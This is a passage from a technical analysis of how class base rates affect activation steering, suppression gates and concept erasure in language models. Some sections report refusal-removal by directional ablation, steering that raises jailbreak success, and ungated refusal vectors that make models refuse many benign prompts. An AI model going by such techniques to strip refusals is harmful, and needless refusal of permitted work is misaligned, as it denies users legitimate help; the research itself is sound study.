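Because DSAS uses its score as the steering strength, the class proportions affect the size of every edit. Its calibration error was only a few hundredths on a balanced test set. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds by a constant, and it changed the error by little more than 0.01. They conclude that there was no systematic miscalibration to correct, which is true at a base rate of 50%. However, a change in base rate adds a constant to the log-odds, which temperature scaling cannot remove and a balanced test set cannot reveal.

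The average of a gate's calibrated scores equals the share of inputs that contain the concept. On balanced data that average is 0.5, so the average score of the concept inputs and the average score of the benign inputs must sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.3, roughly what we would expect from the DSAS gates, which had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88, if the evidence follows bell curves. At a base rate of 1%, concept inputs then contribute 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to the average steering per input, and benign inputs contribute 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297, so benign inputs receive 98% of the steering. The average score is 0.304 while the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, so the calibration error is about 0.29 instead of a few hundredths.

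At a base rate of 90%, less than 5% of the steering is wasted on benign inputs. But concept inputs still receive only 70% of the full edit on average, while a correctly calibrated gate would apply nearly the full edit to most of them.

These figures are per text, as in the calibration test, which scored the average activation of each comment. The base rate per token would be even lower.

Applying the prior correction to a gate that uses its score as the edit strength greatly weakens its edits. With the same bell curves and a base rate of 1%, the average strength falls from 0.3 to about 0.009 on benign inputs and from 0.7 to about 0.07 on concept inputs. The corrected scores are calibrated probabilities, but they are nearly useless as strengths because a tenth of the usual edit may suppress nothing.

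This partly supports the reply from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues that, with a separate multiplier, the gate only has to rank tokens. They can also point to a second version of DSAS, which learns the gate and the edit together. With one choice of function, its gate can output any non-negative number, so the output can't be read as a probability. It still gave better trade-offs than the standard version on Gemma 2 (2B) and roughly equal ones on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B).

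When a gate sets the strength of an edit, the relative sizes of its outputs matter as well as their ranking. The multiplier scales all edits equally, so benign inputs receive 98% of the total steering at any setting. The prior correction also preserves the ranking, but it raises the ratio of average steering on concept inputs to that on benign inputs from 2.3 to about 7. In principle, raising the multiplier tenfold after the correction would restore the average strength on concept inputs while leaving benign ones with about 0.1 instead of 0.3. But a few inputs with very high scores would then receive up to ten times the full edit, and overly strong steering makes text incoherent.

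One experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers trained DSAS gates with different class weights, which shifts the log-odds much as a prior correction does, and compared the results with those from changing the multiplier. They used Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) and three kinds of steering edit. Changing the class weights affected how much toxicity remained, but the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability was no better than with the multiplier, and somewhat worse overall. This is evidence that correcting a soft gate may not help much, but it isn't decisive because the experiment didn't test the two adjustments together.

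### Trade-off curves and the choice of a point

The class-weight experiment compares trade-off curves that don't depend on the base rate. One axis measures how toxic the model's continuations are on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. The other measures performance on benign material, either Wikipedia text or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each axis uses only one kind of input, so changing the proportions of the two kinds doesn't change the curves. A method with a better curve is better at every base rate, so the finding that DSAS improves on ungated steering should still hold when the base rate changes.

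The best point on the curve does move. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, work this out for ROC curves, which plot a classifier's TPR against its FPR as the threshold varies. Two points on such a plot have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_2-\mathrm{TPR}_1}{\mathrm{FPR}_2-\mathrm{FPR}_1} = \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}\,(1-\pi)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}.$$

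In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, and loosening the threshold helps only while TPR rises at least five times as fast as FPR. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false positive, the slope is one fifth, and a much looser threshold is best. If the base rate is 1% and both errors are equally bad, the slope is 99, which usually means a very strict threshold.

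The same reasoning applies to steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at the strength that left the least toxicity while limiting the loss on benign material. They allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, DSAS with a simple steering vector reduced toxicity from 25.5% to 8.6% and MMLU accuracy from 60.8% to 59.8% for Qwen 2.5 (1.5B).

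If 100,000 requests were split evenly between prompts like the toxicity prompts and questions like those in MMLU, this setting would prevent about 8,400 toxic continuations and cause about 500 additional wrong answers. If only one request in a thousand were like the toxicity prompts, it would prevent about 17 toxic continuations and cause about 990 additional wrong answers. The same 3% limit applies in both cases, although the number of toxic continuations prevented differs by a factor of about 500. Real traffic is not made up of exam questions, and a toxic reply may well be worse than a wrong answer, but a developer facing the second mix would probably still want a weaker edit or a more selective gate.

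### Where the prior belongs when there are many gates

Lowering the prior in GAPS for mostly benign traffic, as Fereidouni and colleagues suggest, would disable the method if done neuron by neuron.

The reason is that single neurons carry little evidence. With 700 examples per class, the AUC screen in GAPS has its limit at about 0.61. If the neuron's values follow bell curves with equal variances, an AUC of 0.61 means that the two class averages lie only 0.395 standard deviations apart. The posterior probability of the undesired concept exceeds one half once the value lies more than

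$$\frac{1}{0.395}\,\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

standard deviations past the midpoint between the averages. With equal priors that is the midpoint itself. With a prior of 1% it is 11.6 standard deviations, a value that never occurs in practice, so GAPS would never steer the neuron. With a prior of 90% the cut-off moves 5.6 standard deviations the other way and GAPS would always steer it.

More informative neurons do only slightly better. At a prior of 1%, a neuron with an AUC of 0.9 would need a value 2.5 standard deviations past the midpoint, which only about 5% of concept inputs reach. The toxicity experiments used 5,000 examples per class, enough for the same screening rule to admit neurons with an AUC of 0.54. At the same prior, these neurons would need values about 32 standard deviations past the midpoint.

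The base rate describes the input as a whole, so it should be counted once, after adding up the evidence from all the neurons, and it is a mistake to count it once per neuron. A hundred independent neurons, each with an AUC of 0.61, would together separate the classes by 3.95 standard deviations. At a base rate of 1%, the corrected cut-off for their combined score is 1.2 standard deviations past the midpoint. With this cut-off, the gate catches 79% of concept inputs and fires on fewer than one in a thousand benign ones.

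Real neurons aren't independent, so adding up their evidence as if they were would count the same information several times. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each measurement as independent within a class. These classifiers tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme, but they usually rank examples correctly. Elkan suggests finding the cut-off by experiment instead of calculating it from the formula, and the same should work for a combined score from many neurons.

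GAPS also doesn't operate on raw traffic. When it follows a first gate that is either on or off, such as CAST, its neurons only matter on inputs where that gate has fired, so the relevant prior is the first gate's precision. A first gate that fires on 80% of concept inputs and 2% of benign ones has a precision of 98% on balanced data, 29% at a base rate of 1% and 4% at 0.1%. With this gate, the equal priors in GAPS would be right at a base rate of 2.4%. At 1%, the activation of a neuron with an AUC of 0.61 would have to lie 2.3 standard deviations past the midpoint, compared with 11.6 without the first gate.

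So a good first gate removes much of the base-rate problem, and equal priors are a reasonable default behind it. They also worked well in the experiments. With the loss on benign material capped as before, DSAS alone reduced the toxicity of Gemma-3 (4B) from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the gain came from comparing the two bell curves. Those curves describe all benign inputs, but the benign inputs that pass a first gate are the ones that most resemble the concept. Developers who want to set the prior from the first gate's precision should therefore refit the curves on inputs that pass the gate.

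## Does the base rate matter when every input is edited?

Methods without a gate edit every input, so they have no threshold to set wrongly. The base rate can still affect how well they work. It usually does little harm to the direction of the edit, but it changes the reference point of an erasure method and strongly affects the best strength for the edit.

### Direction

A steering vector δ defined as the difference between the class averages has the same expected value at any base rate, because extra benign examples only make the benign average more precise. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) assume equal numbers of positive and negative examples when they analyse such vectors in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, but the definition doesn't require this.

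The choice of negative set matters more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish negatives that express the opposite of the concept from a random collection of texts without it. If a developer skipped the labelling and used raw traffic as the negative set, it would include some concept inputs, and the vector would be (1 − π)δ. The vector would still point in the right direction, and at a base rate of 1% it would have almost its full length. At 90% it would be a tenth as long, so the same α would give an edit a tenth as strong.

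Logistic regression also gives a stable direction if the true log-odds are linear in the activation. A change in class proportions adds a constant to the log-odds, which the intercept absorbs, so the slope stays the same. Prentice and Pyke proved this in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (1979) for medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people. King and Zeng use the same result in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) to correct only the intercept.

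The assumption fails when the two classes have different spreads. In the toy example, where δ is (3, 4), suppose benign activations have a variance of 1 in both entries, while concept activations have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. A linear probe fitted by least squares divides each entry of δ by the average within-class variance, weighted by the class proportions. On balanced data, those variances are 5 and 1, so the probe points along (0.6, 4). At a base rate of 1%, they are 1.08 and 1, so the probe points along (2.8, 4), which is 26 degrees from the balanced direction. The direction found by logistic regression can also change with the base rate, because the true log-odds are not linear in the activations and the model is therefore misspecified.

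Regularisation has a similar effect. A regression with thousands of activation entries and a few dozen examples usually needs a penalty on large weights. The pull of the data against that penalty is initially proportional to π(1 − π), which is about 25 times smaller at a 1% base rate than on balanced data. A penalty that is light on balanced data can therefore dominate at 1%, and the fitted direction is then almost parallel to δ.

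Pooled principal components are the least stable, because they depend on how much variance the gap between the classes adds. Suppose activations in the toy example also varied with an unrelated property, such as text length, and the variance along that direction was 3 higher than the variance within each class along the arrow. The first principal component would be the arrow on balanced data, but the text-length direction when the base rate was below about 14% or above about 86%.

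These calculations apply when a developer refits a direction on data with a different mix. A vector already in use doesn't change when the traffic does. With principal components, refitting at the natural rate of a rare concept would produce a worse direction.

It is worth getting the direction right, because nearly all of the effect comes from it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models on seven behaviours using differences of class averages. On held-out multiple-choice questions, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels.

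### Reference point

Class proportions affect erasure more directly, through its reference point. With only two classes, the formula in *LEACE* reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\, w^{\top}(x - \mathbb{E}[x]), \qquad w^{\top}\delta = 1.$$

The vector $w$ reads how much of the concept an activation contains, and the edit removes that amount along δ.

To see what depends on the base rate, start with the covariance between activation and label, which is π(1 − π)δ. The proportions change its length but not its direction, and the projection in the formula ignores length. Next, $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where Σ is the covariance of all activations pooled. Σ equals the average covariance within the classes plus $\pi(1-\pi)\delta\delta^{\top}$. The second term only rescales $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the condition $w^{\top}\delta = 1$ undoes the rescaling. If both classes have the same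 covariance, $w$ therefore doesn't depend on π. If they don't, $w$ turns just as the least-squares probe did. The average activation, however, always depends on π:

$$\mathbb{E}[x] = \mu_0 + \pi\delta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the benign average.

The effects of a changed base rate described here are predictions from the formula, and no experiment in *LEACE* tests them. An edit fitted on balanced data sends both class averages to $\mu_0 + 0.5\delta$. This moves the average benign activation 0.5δ towards the concept and the average concept activation 0.5δ away from it. In balanced traffic these shifts cancel. At a base rate of 1%, almost every input is benign, so the average over all traffic shifts by 0.49δ towards the concept the developer wanted to remove. At 90%, it shifts by 0.4δ away from the concept.

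The erasure still works because the class averages coincide whatever the mix of traffic. A developer who tested only whether a probe could still find the concept would see a perfect result at every base rate, and would miss that the edit had moved the whole population of activations to an unusual region.

In the toy example, the class averages score 1.4 and 6.4. The edit gives every activation the reference point's score, so the choice of reference point changes the edit.

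| Reference point | Score after the edit | Shift of average benign input | Shift of average concept input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.4 | −6.4 |
| Benign average | 1.4 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Average of balanced data | 3.9 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Average of traffic at π = 1% | 1.45 | +0.05 | −4.95 |
| Average of traffic at π = 90% | 5.9 | +4.5 | −0.5 |

For a rare concept, a simple repair is to replace $\mathbb{E}[x]$ with the average of unlabelled deployment activations, which puts the reference point almost exactly at the benign average. This also makes the edits smaller. If the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 2, as before, the balanced edit moves a typical activation by 3.2 units (the root mean square) at any base rate. The corrected reference point reduces this to 2.1 units at a base rate of 1%. Most of the remaining movement comes from the ordinary scatter of benign activations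 along the arrow, which erasure removes wherever the reference point lies.

For a common concept, the same repair is probably a mistake. At a base rate of 90%, the deployment average lies close to the concept average, so erasure around it changes concept inputs very little and pushes benign ones nearly all the way to the concept average. This is the smallest edit that hides the label, which is the goal in *LEACE*, but a developer who wants less of the behaviour needs activations that look benign. The benign average is a better reference point for that, and it stays correct when the base rate changes because it doesn't depend on class proportions.

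Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, compared two of these reference points, zero and the average of one class. They targeted refusal, so harmless prompts, which the models normally answer, served as the benign class. Directional ablation, the usual way to remove refusal, subtracts an activation's whole component along the refusal vector. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) writes this as $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$ and applies it at every layer and token. The formula has no term for an average, so class proportions can't affect it, but it treats the zero vector as the point where the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues object that typical activations often lie far from zero. They add back the harmless average's component along the refusal vector, so that edited activations end up where harmless ones normally lie along it.

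Directional ablation made Hermes Eagle, a recurrent model from the RWKV v5 family, output strings of digits and fragments. The same model wrote coherent text when the edit used the harmless average as its reference point. Ablation had worked on other models, so how much the reference point matters seems to depend on where a model's activations lie.

Results on Llama 3 8B suggest that even moving activations to the harmless average may not go far enough to remove refusal. Marshall and colleagues looked for a setting at which the model would treat harmful and harmless prompts alike. For removing refusal, they found that setting half of δ beyond the harmless average, whereas a balanced *LEACE* fit would put activations half of δ on the other side of that average. In their preliminary tests, *LEACE* did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse. A misplaced reference point is one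 possible reason, but they did not isolate the cause, and *LEACE* also differs in how it measures the concept.

The best evidence that *LEACE* does little damage comes from a test in which the calibration and deployment data matched. Its developers removed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models. They fitted the edit on about four million tokens of ordinary pretraining text and tested it on more text of the same kind, so the reference point was already the deployment average. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method with no reference point raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency. The older method also ignores correlations between activation entries, so the reference point may explain only part of the gap.

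### Strength

Plain steering has no reference point and, with a difference of class averages, a stable direction. What remains is the strength α. An ungated edit helps only where the concept is present and can do harm everywhere else, so its net benefit per input is

$$N(\alpha) = \pi B(\alpha) - (1-\pi)\,C(\alpha),$$

where $B$ is the average benefit on a concept input and $C$ the average cost on a benign one. The best strength is where the two marginal effects balance:

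$$\frac{B'(\alpha)}{C'(\alpha)} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

As an illustration not drawn from any model, let $B = 1 - e^{-\alpha}$, so that suppression approaches completeness with diminishing returns, and let $C = 0.05\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 1$, the harm to one benign input is then a twentieth of the value of fully suppressing the concept in one input.

| Base rate | Best strength | Net benefit at best strength | Net benefit at 1.75 (best for balanced data) |
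|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.0005 | −0.143 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.029 | −0.055 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.812 | 0.728 |

When the concept is more common in deployment than in calibration, the strength calibrated on balanced data loses about a tenth of the achievable benefit. But at any base rate below 16%, using that strength is worse than not editing, which has a net benefit of zero. At a base rate of 1%, choosing the right strength avoids the harm but achieves almost nothing, because even perfect suppression without side effects would have a net benefit of only 0.01.

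How far this generalises depends on the shapes of the two curves. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives that the benefit grows linearly with the length of the steering vector and the loss of helpfulness grows with its square, and finds both patterns in experiments. If the curves have those shapes, the best strength for a rare concept is roughly proportional to the odds π/(1 − π), and the net benefit at that strength is roughly proportional to the square of the base rate, so for a concept ten times rarer, the best edit is about a tenth as strong and gives about a hundredth of the net benefit.

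*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) offers less direct support. It measures the damage from moving an activation $h$ to $x$ as $(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma(x-h)$, where Σ is now the average of $hh^{\top}$ over a reference set of activations, so movement counts for more along directions where activations from ordinary text are large. For a plain steering edit, this equals $\alpha^2 v^{\top}\Sigma v$, again quadratic in strength. On Qwen2.5-14B, the measure's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Computing Σ requires no labels, so a developer could estimate the damage from real traffic.

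Two other findings suggest that the case for steering against rare concepts is even weaker. One is that the effect of steering on the target can be S-shaped. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for the probability of a concept in a simplified transformer, and tested their predictions on eleven language models. If a model is almost certain to show a behaviour, steering it slightly away will change little. If we replace the benefit curve with $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$, which starts flat, the best strengths at base rates of 50% and 90% are 1.9 and 3.5, close to their earlier values, but the best strength is zero below a base rate of 4.8%.

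The other finding, from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), is that side effects on other behaviours grow almost linearly with strength over the range where the text stays intact. Some of these changes may be welcome, but if they are harmful on balance, even a tiny edit does harm in proportion to its size. With this harm set to $C = 0.05\alpha$ and the original benefit curve, the best strength is again zero when the base rate is below 4.8%.

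All of these curves are based on the assumption that usefulness keeps falling as edits get stronger, and experimental results largely support it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) varied the strength of one kind of steering on Llama 3.1 8B in four tasks, and usefulness fell rapidly and steadily as strength rose. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that such losses occur because larger edits push activations further from the region the model learned to handle during training.

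### Measured costs on benign inputs

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of ungated steering on benign prompts. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, then generated 19 harmful variants and 10 benign neighbours of each prompt. The neighbours either kept the prompt's structure or reused its key words. One method they tested adds a refusal vector to every input. They identified refusals with an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels 92.6% of the time.

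The table gives the refusals that ungated steering added. The break-even column shows the share of prompts that would have to be harmful for needless refusals to equal warranted ones. Canesse and colleagues did not calculate this share.

| Model | Added refusals per 100 harmful prompts | Added refusals per 100 benign neighbours | Break-even share of harmful prompts | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
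|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 | 31.8 | 36% | −20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 36.0 | 38% | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 49.3 | 46% | −6.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.9 | 70.4 | 51% | −17.2 |

Results on ordinary prompts won't necessarily be better than on the benign neighbours, even though the neighbours are deliberately confusing, because an ungated edit shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount. When Lee and colleagues steered Hermes 2 Pro without a gate, for example, it refused most ordinary harmless prompts.

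Ungated steering also lowered scores on MMLU, which is far from the target, and Llama 3.1 8B lost the least. If half of 100,000 requests to that model were harmful and the rest resembled MMLU questions, ungated steering would add about 28,600 warranted refusals and cause about 3,100 wrong answers. If 1% were harmful, it would add about 570 warranted refusals and cause about 6,100 wrong answers. CAST, which uses a gate, lost at most 3.4 points on the same four models, but it also caught fewer harmful prompts.

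Developers often cap such losses, and Raj tested how well this works. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction (more of the behaviour or less), Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the chosen strength was zero in 32 cases. Of the other 24, only 9 still worked and stayed within the limit on fresh data. With a limit of 3 points, 55 strengths were nonzero, and 40 of those passed the same test. The test was strict, requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point may reflect noise.

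A fixed budget doesn't account for the base rate, and even the strictest of these budgets is loose when the concept is rare. If 1% of inputs contain the concept, losing 1 percentage point on the rest means about one spoiled answer for every concept input. At 0.076%, the rate of severe reality distortion in Claude conversations, the same loss means about 13 spoiled answers for every concept input.

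A budget also limits only the losses that the developer measures. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj had left out of the selection, fell by 10.2 points on average. This drop was nearly as large as the average gain on the target behaviours, although the two are in different units. The test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, another measure outside the budget, rose by 6.6%.

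Side effects are not limited to test scores. Ong and colleagues steered three models at every token and had another model rate the responses on 67 behaviours, from conciseness to handling of risky requests. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the pattern was a difference between longer, more elaborate answers and shorter ones. Many users would hardly notice a change of a quarter of a point, but when an ungated edit targets a rare behaviour, almost everyone affected had no need of the edit.

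### Costs on other harmful inputs

An input can lack the target concept and still be dangerous for another reason. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models on traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. In the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, the effect closely followed the overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. On benign prompts, a vector that overlapped with the refusal direction sharply increased needless refusals, while one that opposed it reduced them.

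Removing the overlapping component from the vectors reduced their average effect on jailbreaks by only about 15% to 25% in those larger models. A developer can check a vector for overlap with refusal, but can't rely on removing the overlap to make the vector harmless. Ong and colleagues are more sceptical of the check itself, because low similarity to the refusal direction did not indicate in their data that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

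Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered models for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, on both harmful requests and questions about corrigibility. With one standard steering method, attacks on Gemma 3 4B succeeded for 42.5% of 1,073 harmful requests. The rate fell to 14.4%, with little change in corrigibility, when they replaced part of the steered layer with a network trained to preserve normal behaviour under steering. Much of the original vulnerability was therefore an avoidable side effect.

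In the net-benefit model, $C$ is therefore an average over different kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is. A vector that weakens refusal does little harm in a coding assistant that rarely receives harmful requests, but much more in a service that attracts them. So two deployments with the same base rate for the target concept can need different strengths.

### Cheaper edits or fewer edits

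Several of these studies try to reduce the damage each edit does. Nguyen and colleagues choose the least damaging edit that reaches a given alignment with the target direction, and report up to 20% better accuracy than plain vector addition for the same steering success. *Don't Lose Focus* attributes much of the damage to attention drifting away from important tokens, and preserves usefulness by restricting the edit to reduce that drift.

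Another approach is to steer activations toward a target position along the steering direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods that do this with uniform steering. On Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering for honesty left activations up to about 50 units from the target as strength increased, compared with about 15 for the targeted methods. Strong uniform steering also made the text less coherent.

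In the illustrative model with a base rate of 1%, cutting the harm per edited benign input to a tenth raises the best net benefit from 0.0005 to 0.0027. Keeping the original harm but adding a gate that fires on 80% of concept inputs and 2% of benign ones raises it to 0.0042, with a best strength of 1.2 instead of 0.09. For a rare concept, a moderately good gate therefore increases net benefit more than a tenfold reduction in the edit's harm to benign inputs.

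## What do experiments show when only the class proportions change?

Experiments on classifiers show, as the calculations do, that a change in class proportions makes a fixed threshold wrong but hardly affects how well the classifier ranks inputs. These experiments measure only the classifier, and no published experiment appears to vary prevalence alone and measure what a suppressed language model writes.

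### A probe moved to new data

In these experiments, the probe most similar to a suppression gate is one for video-language models, which answer questions about video. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) tested whether such a model's activations show that it has seen enough to answer. They call a window of video "ready" if it contains the evidence needed to answer the question. Their probe, much like the DSAS gate, is a logistic regression on the activations of an otherwise unchanged model.

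Twelve evaluations compared the probe's old threshold with the best possible one, keeping its layer, direction and scaling fixed. In seven of them, between 13% and 29% of the windows were ready, and the old threshold was on average 23.3 percentage points less accurate than the best one. In the other five, exactly half of the windows were ready, and the difference was only 0.8 points. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of the lost accuracy in the seven imbalanced evaluations. In the balanced ones, the same refitting lowered accuracy, presumably because eight videos give a noisy threshold and there was almost nothing to correct.

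These results show that the threshold caused the loss. Moving a threshold can't change the order in which a probe ranks windows, so any accuracy that a new threshold recovers was lost because of the old threshold, not the probe's direction. The ranking also stayed informative on OVO-Bench, a public benchmark outside the probe's training data, where its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe fitted on OVO-Bench itself.

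It is less clear why the threshold was wrong. Ben-Ami and colleagues call the gain from refitting "entirely a base-rate effect", but their figures for OVO-Bench don't fit that explanation. They had fitted this probe on data in which 68.8% of windows were ready, compared with only 13.1% in OVO-Bench. Fewer ready windows should have lowered the average score, but it was 0.94, and the probe called 99.3% of windows ready. If only the proportions had changed, and the scores in each class followed bell curves, the probe would have called about 61% of windows ready, with an accuracy of about 50%. Its actual accuracy was 13.8%, so the scores within the classes must have changed too.

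The researchers refitted the threshold in two ways. The first maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which does not depend on class proportions, so it finds the threshold that would suit balanced data from the new source. The second adds a constant to the log-odds to match the labels in the eight videos, so it reflects their class proportions. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the base rate contributed.

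| Evaluation | Share of windows ready | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, refitted without proportions | Accuracy, refitted with proportions | Accuracy of always answering "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

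Taking the proportions into account improved results by 8 to 21 points. A balanced threshold loses roughly that much at these base rates, even when it is set on the right kind of data. The rest of the loss on OVO-Bench and ActivityNet probably reflects other differences between the datasets, although some of the remainder on OVO-Bench also comes from the 68.8% in the original data.

Refitting the threshold helps less than these gains suggest. Across the seven evaluations, even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready", and on OVO-Bench it was slightly less accurate. Refitting mostly stops the probe from firing, as the corrected threshold did in the toy example at a base rate of 1%. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore use the ranking of the probe's scores instead. In one of their methods, the model answers from whichever window scored highest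 before a deadline, which needs no threshold. A suppression gate usually can't do this because it has to decide about each input as it arrives.

A threshold that is too low is also easy to miss when the concept is common. On a benchmark where most windows were ready, the same fault reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 67.4%. A developer who tested an overactive gate mainly on harmful prompts could likewise conclude that it worked almost correctly.

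### Test sets resampled to new proportions

A cleaner design draws test sets with different class proportions from one pool of labelled data, so the inputs within each class stay the same. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) did this for 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They tuned neural networks' decision thresholds on balanced data, then tested the networks on sets with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1.

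Calibration error generally grew as the class proportions moved away from balance. Temperature scaling, which can't add a constant to the log-odds, did not prevent this. A version that could add a constant, fitted with the calibration examples weighted to match the deployment proportions, kept the error close to zero. It also worked when the researchers gave it slightly wrong proportions. This recalibration reduced the loss from wrong decisions by an average of 25%.

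Thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not carry over to other class proportions, including those tuned for the best F1 score, and CAST sets its gate with the same kind of search. Without recalibration, F1 at a ratio of ten to one differed from its value on the balanced set by as much as 0.46, and accuracy by as much as 0.18.

Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers that used the same image data explicitly mentioned recalibration. Their journal follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), still describes the effect of prevalence shifts as often overlooked.

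A ratio of ten to one corresponds to a base rate of 9%. The correction depends on the log-odds, and on that scale 9% is only a third of the way from 50% to 0.1%.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found much smaller effects with a similar design. A typed decision model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers tested a commercial one called Jev, two open ones, the language models behind the two open ones, and two ordinary trained classifiers. They used five datasets with between 3 and 150 classes and drew new class proportions at random around those of the training data.

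Moderate shifts added little to the systems' existing calibration errors. The table gives Jev's error in percentage points, averaged over 200 random mixes. The label-free correction estimates the new proportions from unlabelled inputs. The last column shows the error after also recalibrating on labelled data from before the shift.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Error added by the shift | Total error, uncorrected | After label-free correction | After correction with the true proportions | After labelled recalibration and label-free correction |
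|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment (3) | +0.2 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Hate speech (3) | −1.0 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 7.1 |
| Question type (6) | +1.4 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Home-assistant requests (64) | +0.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| General assistant requests (150) | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In the main test, which used 50 mixes fixed in advance, the label-free correction reduced Jev's error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The effects on the other three datasets were not statistically significant. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, the reductions were 1.7 points on financial sentiment and 2.0 on hate speech, so their size depends somewhat on which mixes are used. On hate speech, even knowing the true proportions would leave an error of 18 points, so most of that error has other causes. Using labelled data removed much more of it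 than the label-free correction did.

The correction also depends on its starting estimate. Iqbal and colleagues used Jev's average prediction on unshifted data. When they used the true class proportions of the training data instead, the error on financial sentiment rose to 17.2 points, well above the 10.7 without any correction. Jev's predictions favor some classes even without a shift, and the procedure then treats that bias as a change in proportions. The same could happen with a suppression gate. If its average score on fresh balanced data is 0.6, a correction that starts from 0.5 would treat the difference as a change in proportions.

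### Why moderate shifts may understate the problem

The shifts in these experiments were much smaller than a move from 50% to 0.1%, so the results don't show that such a move does little harm. With three equally common classes, the moderate setting takes a given class from 33% to below 1% in only about 2% of random mixes. Under a stronger setting, this happens in about 43% of mixes, and average calibration errors rose by up to 4.8 points.

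The effect in a deployment, which has its own class mix, can also be much larger than the average across mixes. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted the most confident 80% of answers and measured how many accepted answers were wrong. For Jev on financial sentiment, the average error rate across 200 mixes barely changed, from 20.5% to 20.9%. But one mix raised Jev's error rate on hate speech by 22 points, and another raised the error rate of Qwen3.5-4B, one of the underlying language models, by 35 points on financial sentiment.

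How they measured calibration may matter even more. They compared the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer was right, pooling all answers regardless of class. For a gate with two symmetric classes, this measure doesn't change with the base rate. The toy gate with the balanced threshold classifies 89.4% of each class correctly, so its accuracy and average confidence are both 89.4% at any base rate. At a base rate of 1%, it is far too confident when it answers "concept" and slightly underconfident when it answers "benign". Pooling cancels these errors exactly, even though only 8% of the gate's firings are correct.

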